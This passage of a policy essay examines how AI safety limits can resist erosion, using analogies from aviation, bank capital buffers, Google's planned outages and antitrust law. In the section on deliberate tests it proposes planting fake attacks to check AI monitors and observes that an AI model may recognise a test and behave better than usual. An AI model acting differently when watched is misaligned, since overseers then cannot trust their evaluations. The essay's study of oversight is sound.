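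METR's first big test went better than these critics might have expected and showed that Anthropic had not yet captured it. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's conclusion that the company had not crossed its threshold for automated research by July. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions.

Even so, Karpf is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Having legal powers does not guarantee a good result. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had been too slow to force it to act. A separate authority therefore needs both the power to say no and a reason to use that power before the damage is obvious.

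### Who has to prove what

A limit is harder to relax when the developer must prove that the change is safe than when critics must prove that it is dangerous, because evidence about a rare danger is often too weak to prove either. Suppose a developer wants to let an AI agent work without supervision and has 100 trials with no serious harm. Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials, so if the developer must prove safety, the limit stays. But the 100 trials can't show that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 either, so the limit would be lifted if critics had to prove danger.

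The FAA requires an airline that wants to fly farther from an airport to show that the risk stays acceptable. Before the Challenger launch, NASA instead put the burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to wait.

The FAA also resisted an argument based on past success. Until 2007, its rules for long flights hardly applied to airliners with three or four engines. When it proposed extending them, the operators and manufacturers of these aircraft replied that 35 years of safe flying had shown the rules to be unnecessary. The FAA answered that airlines were now using more remote routes, including some over the North Pole, and that diversion airports in places such as the Aleutian Islands had closed.

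It also had a calculation from Boeing that showed a danger without a crash having to happen first. Boeing had studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours after take-off, the aircraft would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel, and could reach neither its destination nor its starting point. The FAA extended the rules to passenger flights more than 180 minutes from an airport but exempted most cargo flights because it could not justify the cost.

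A burden of proof protects a limit only if the people who judge the proof do so carefully. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Engineers had recently completed its safety case, the document meant to show that the aircraft was safe to fly, but had left about 40% of the hazards open. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official review (2009) that the work had become a paperwork exercise, because those involved assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

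An AI company that writes a safety case for its next model faces the same temptation, particularly if it also judges the case itself. Specifying the tests in advance and paying someone to argue against the case would help. OpenAI's evolving limits, which depend on confidence in safety methods, would need both measures.

### Margins that grow in good times

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, designed a safety margin that is meant to grow while business is good. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The countercyclical capital buffer requires extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Regulators raise the buffer when lending grows unusually fast and release it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending despite losses.

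The committee's guide compares a country's total credit, as a percentage of its annual output, with the long-term trend. If credit is g percentage points above trend, and g lies between 2 and 10, the suggested buffer is

2.5% × (g − 2)/8.

At 6 points above trend, for example, the guide suggests 1.25%. Regulators do not have to follow it.

Many countries didn't use the countercyclical capital buffer for banks. The US Federal Reserve adopted its version in 2016 and kept it at zero throughout the boom before the pandemic. About a dozen European countries had a buffer above zero by early 2020, and most of them reduced it when the pandemic began. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and had raised it to 2% by July 2023.

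The buffer's weakness is that officials have to raise it when nothing seems wrong, which is when success pressure is strongest. Some regulators have responded by keeping it above zero in normal times, so they have something to release even if they don't recognise a boom. Spain tried a more automatic approach in 2000, with a formula that made banks set money aside while lending was growing. The formula worked as designed, but the losses after 2008 were much larger than the reserves. Automatic rules don't depend on reluctant officials to act, but someone still has to decide how large the reserves should be.

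An AI developer could widen its safety margin when progress speeds up. Suppose it tests its models every six months, and effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold in a normal year. Effective compute then grows about threefold between tests, so a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's former one is enough. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows ninefold between tests and can exceed the buffer before the next test. A rule could automatically widen the buffer or shorten the interval in response. Anthropic did the opposite in 2024, when it dropped the fixed buffer and doubled the interval.

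Banks get up to a year's notice before their required capital buffer rises, while a cut takes effect at once. For AI limits it would be safer to reverse this timing, tightening at once and giving notice before relaxing, so that outsiders have time to object.

### Failing on purpose

Chubby is a Google service that the company's other programs use to coordinate, for example to agree on which machine is in charge. It failed so rarely that engineers built services that could not run without it, although Google had never promised such reliability. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too.

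The Google engineer Marc Alvidrez describes the remedy in the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). If Chubby has exceeded its availability target for the quarter, staff deliberately take it down. With a target of 99.99%, for instance, they could switch it off for up to 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out while someone is ready to restore it. The outage uses up the spare uptime before other people can build on it, which prevents the hidden reliance Rasmussen saw with safety improvements such as better brakes.

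Deliberate tests can also show that a defence doesn't work, even if nobody has recently attacked it. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. American airports had gone more than a decade without another attack like that of September 2001, but the screeners' ability to find such items evidently had little to do with it.

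AI companies already pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. They could also plant imitation attacks among the work of their own AI agents, without telling the people who watch the monitoring system. If the monitor caught all 60 attacks planted in a quarter, its miss rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 5%. A company could also plan an outage, switching off its most capable agents for a day to see whether staff can still do essential work. If they can't, the company will find it very hard to pause those agents in an emergency.

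Such tests cost money and annoy people, so a successful company will be tempted to cut them, as managers at NASA wanted to do with software tests. They also find only the weaknesses that testers think to look for, and an AI model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Some services are too important to switch off, so a hospital that relied on an AI system for urgent diagnoses would have to find another way to practise working without it.

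### Shared and legal limits

Under all of these designs, a company still gains an advantage when it relaxes a limit and its rivals don't. A limit shared by all the rivals removes that advantage, provided that someone can detect a breach and make the expected penalty at least as large as the gain.

Companies may not be free to agree on such a limit. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to badly designed, dangerous structures. The Court ruled that nobody may defend a restraint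 on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so AI companies could probably agree more easily on how to test a model than on how quickly to build the next one.

There is good reason for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main US carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-reducing equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A private agreement among AI developers could likewise slow safety research, or protect its members from a newcomer with a safer product.

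A law avoids the antitrust problem and binds companies that would never have signed an agreement. Amodei's November proposal would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, so a company could no longer dismiss evaluators it found inconvenient. In passages Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they complied with the law. A federal ceiling would be worse after an incident, because states could not tighten their rules while Congress debated.

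Utah's prescribing pilot may still face federal limits. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needed federal approval, and whether an AI tool may legally prescribe at all. The state's AI policy office also can't waive a state rule alone, because the agency that regulates the industry must take part, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's Medical Board still objected to the earlier renewal pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials defended the safeguards but promised to involve the board more in future.

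A national law does not bind foreign companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may still be good to start with domestic rules rather than wait for an international agreement. Some proposals include an escape clause in case competitors are not bound by the same limit. In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a company would commit to a safe speed of development unless this would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception is reasonable for one company acting alone, but it suspends the limit under the conditions that make a race dangerous. The word "demonstrably" would help only if someone other than the company judged whether the competitor was less cautious.

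Laws can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If compulsory testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $100 million. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf makes a version of this charge, objecting that Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. He prefers regulators who don't take their rules from the industry, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

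Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. This only partly answers the charge, since the exemption would end when a small company became a serious rival. The charge is weaker against a speed limit, which restricts the leaders most and lets others catch up. Having fewer competitors might even reduce racing, based on the Chicago model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. But a few very large companies would also find it easier to lobby for weaker limits, so a law that entrenched them could end up being weakened.

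### When a limit should move but can't

A limit that is hard to relax can also do harm. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because their sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The ban made sense for the loud aircraft of the time. But it limited speed rather than noise, so it also covered aircraft too quiet to disturb anyone, and manufacturers had much less reason to develop them. In June 2025, 52 years later, an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. A limit defined by the harm it was meant to prevent would have allowed quiet supersonic flight without a change in the law.

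Delaying the release of an AI system can do more harm than releasing it. Suppose a system could save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 2% chance that releasing it would kill 100,000 people. That risk amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. If a test could show within one year whether the system is dangerous, about 1,000 people would die during the wait, so waiting would be the better choice. If the test took three years, the wait would lead to about 3,000 deaths, and it would be better to release the system at once. These numbers are invented, and a real decision would also have to allow for the chance that the test is wrong. But the example shows why a strict release rule should come with money for the tests and a deadline for the authority to answer.

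Rigid limits also lose support. If a developer has clearly met every sensible condition and still can't proceed, its staff will come to see the rules as an obstacle, including the ones that matter. The airliner limit probably lasted because airlines knew what they had to do to fly farther, and the FAA let them fly farther once they had done it.

| Design | Pressure it mainly resists | Evidence | Main weakness |
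|---|---|---|---|
| Release criteria fixed in advance | Success | Strong for airliners; Utah's AI pilot is too new to judge | Nobody checks dangers that the criteria leave out |
| Separate authority | Both | The 737 MAX shows the danger of doing without one; METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic | The company may overrule or dismiss it |
| Burden of proof on whoever wants to relax | Success | The FAA tightened its rules despite 35 safe years; the Nimrod safety case failed | It can become paperwork |
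| Buffer that grows in good times | Success | Some banking regulators used it before the pandemic; the US kept it at zero | Officials must raise it when nothing seems wrong |
| Deliberate tests and outages | Success | They quickly expose faults and hidden reliance | Testers miss what they don't think of; an AI model may recognise a test |
| Shared and legal limits | Competitive | Load lines have lasted since the nineteenth century | Lawmakers can lower them; they may protect leading companies |
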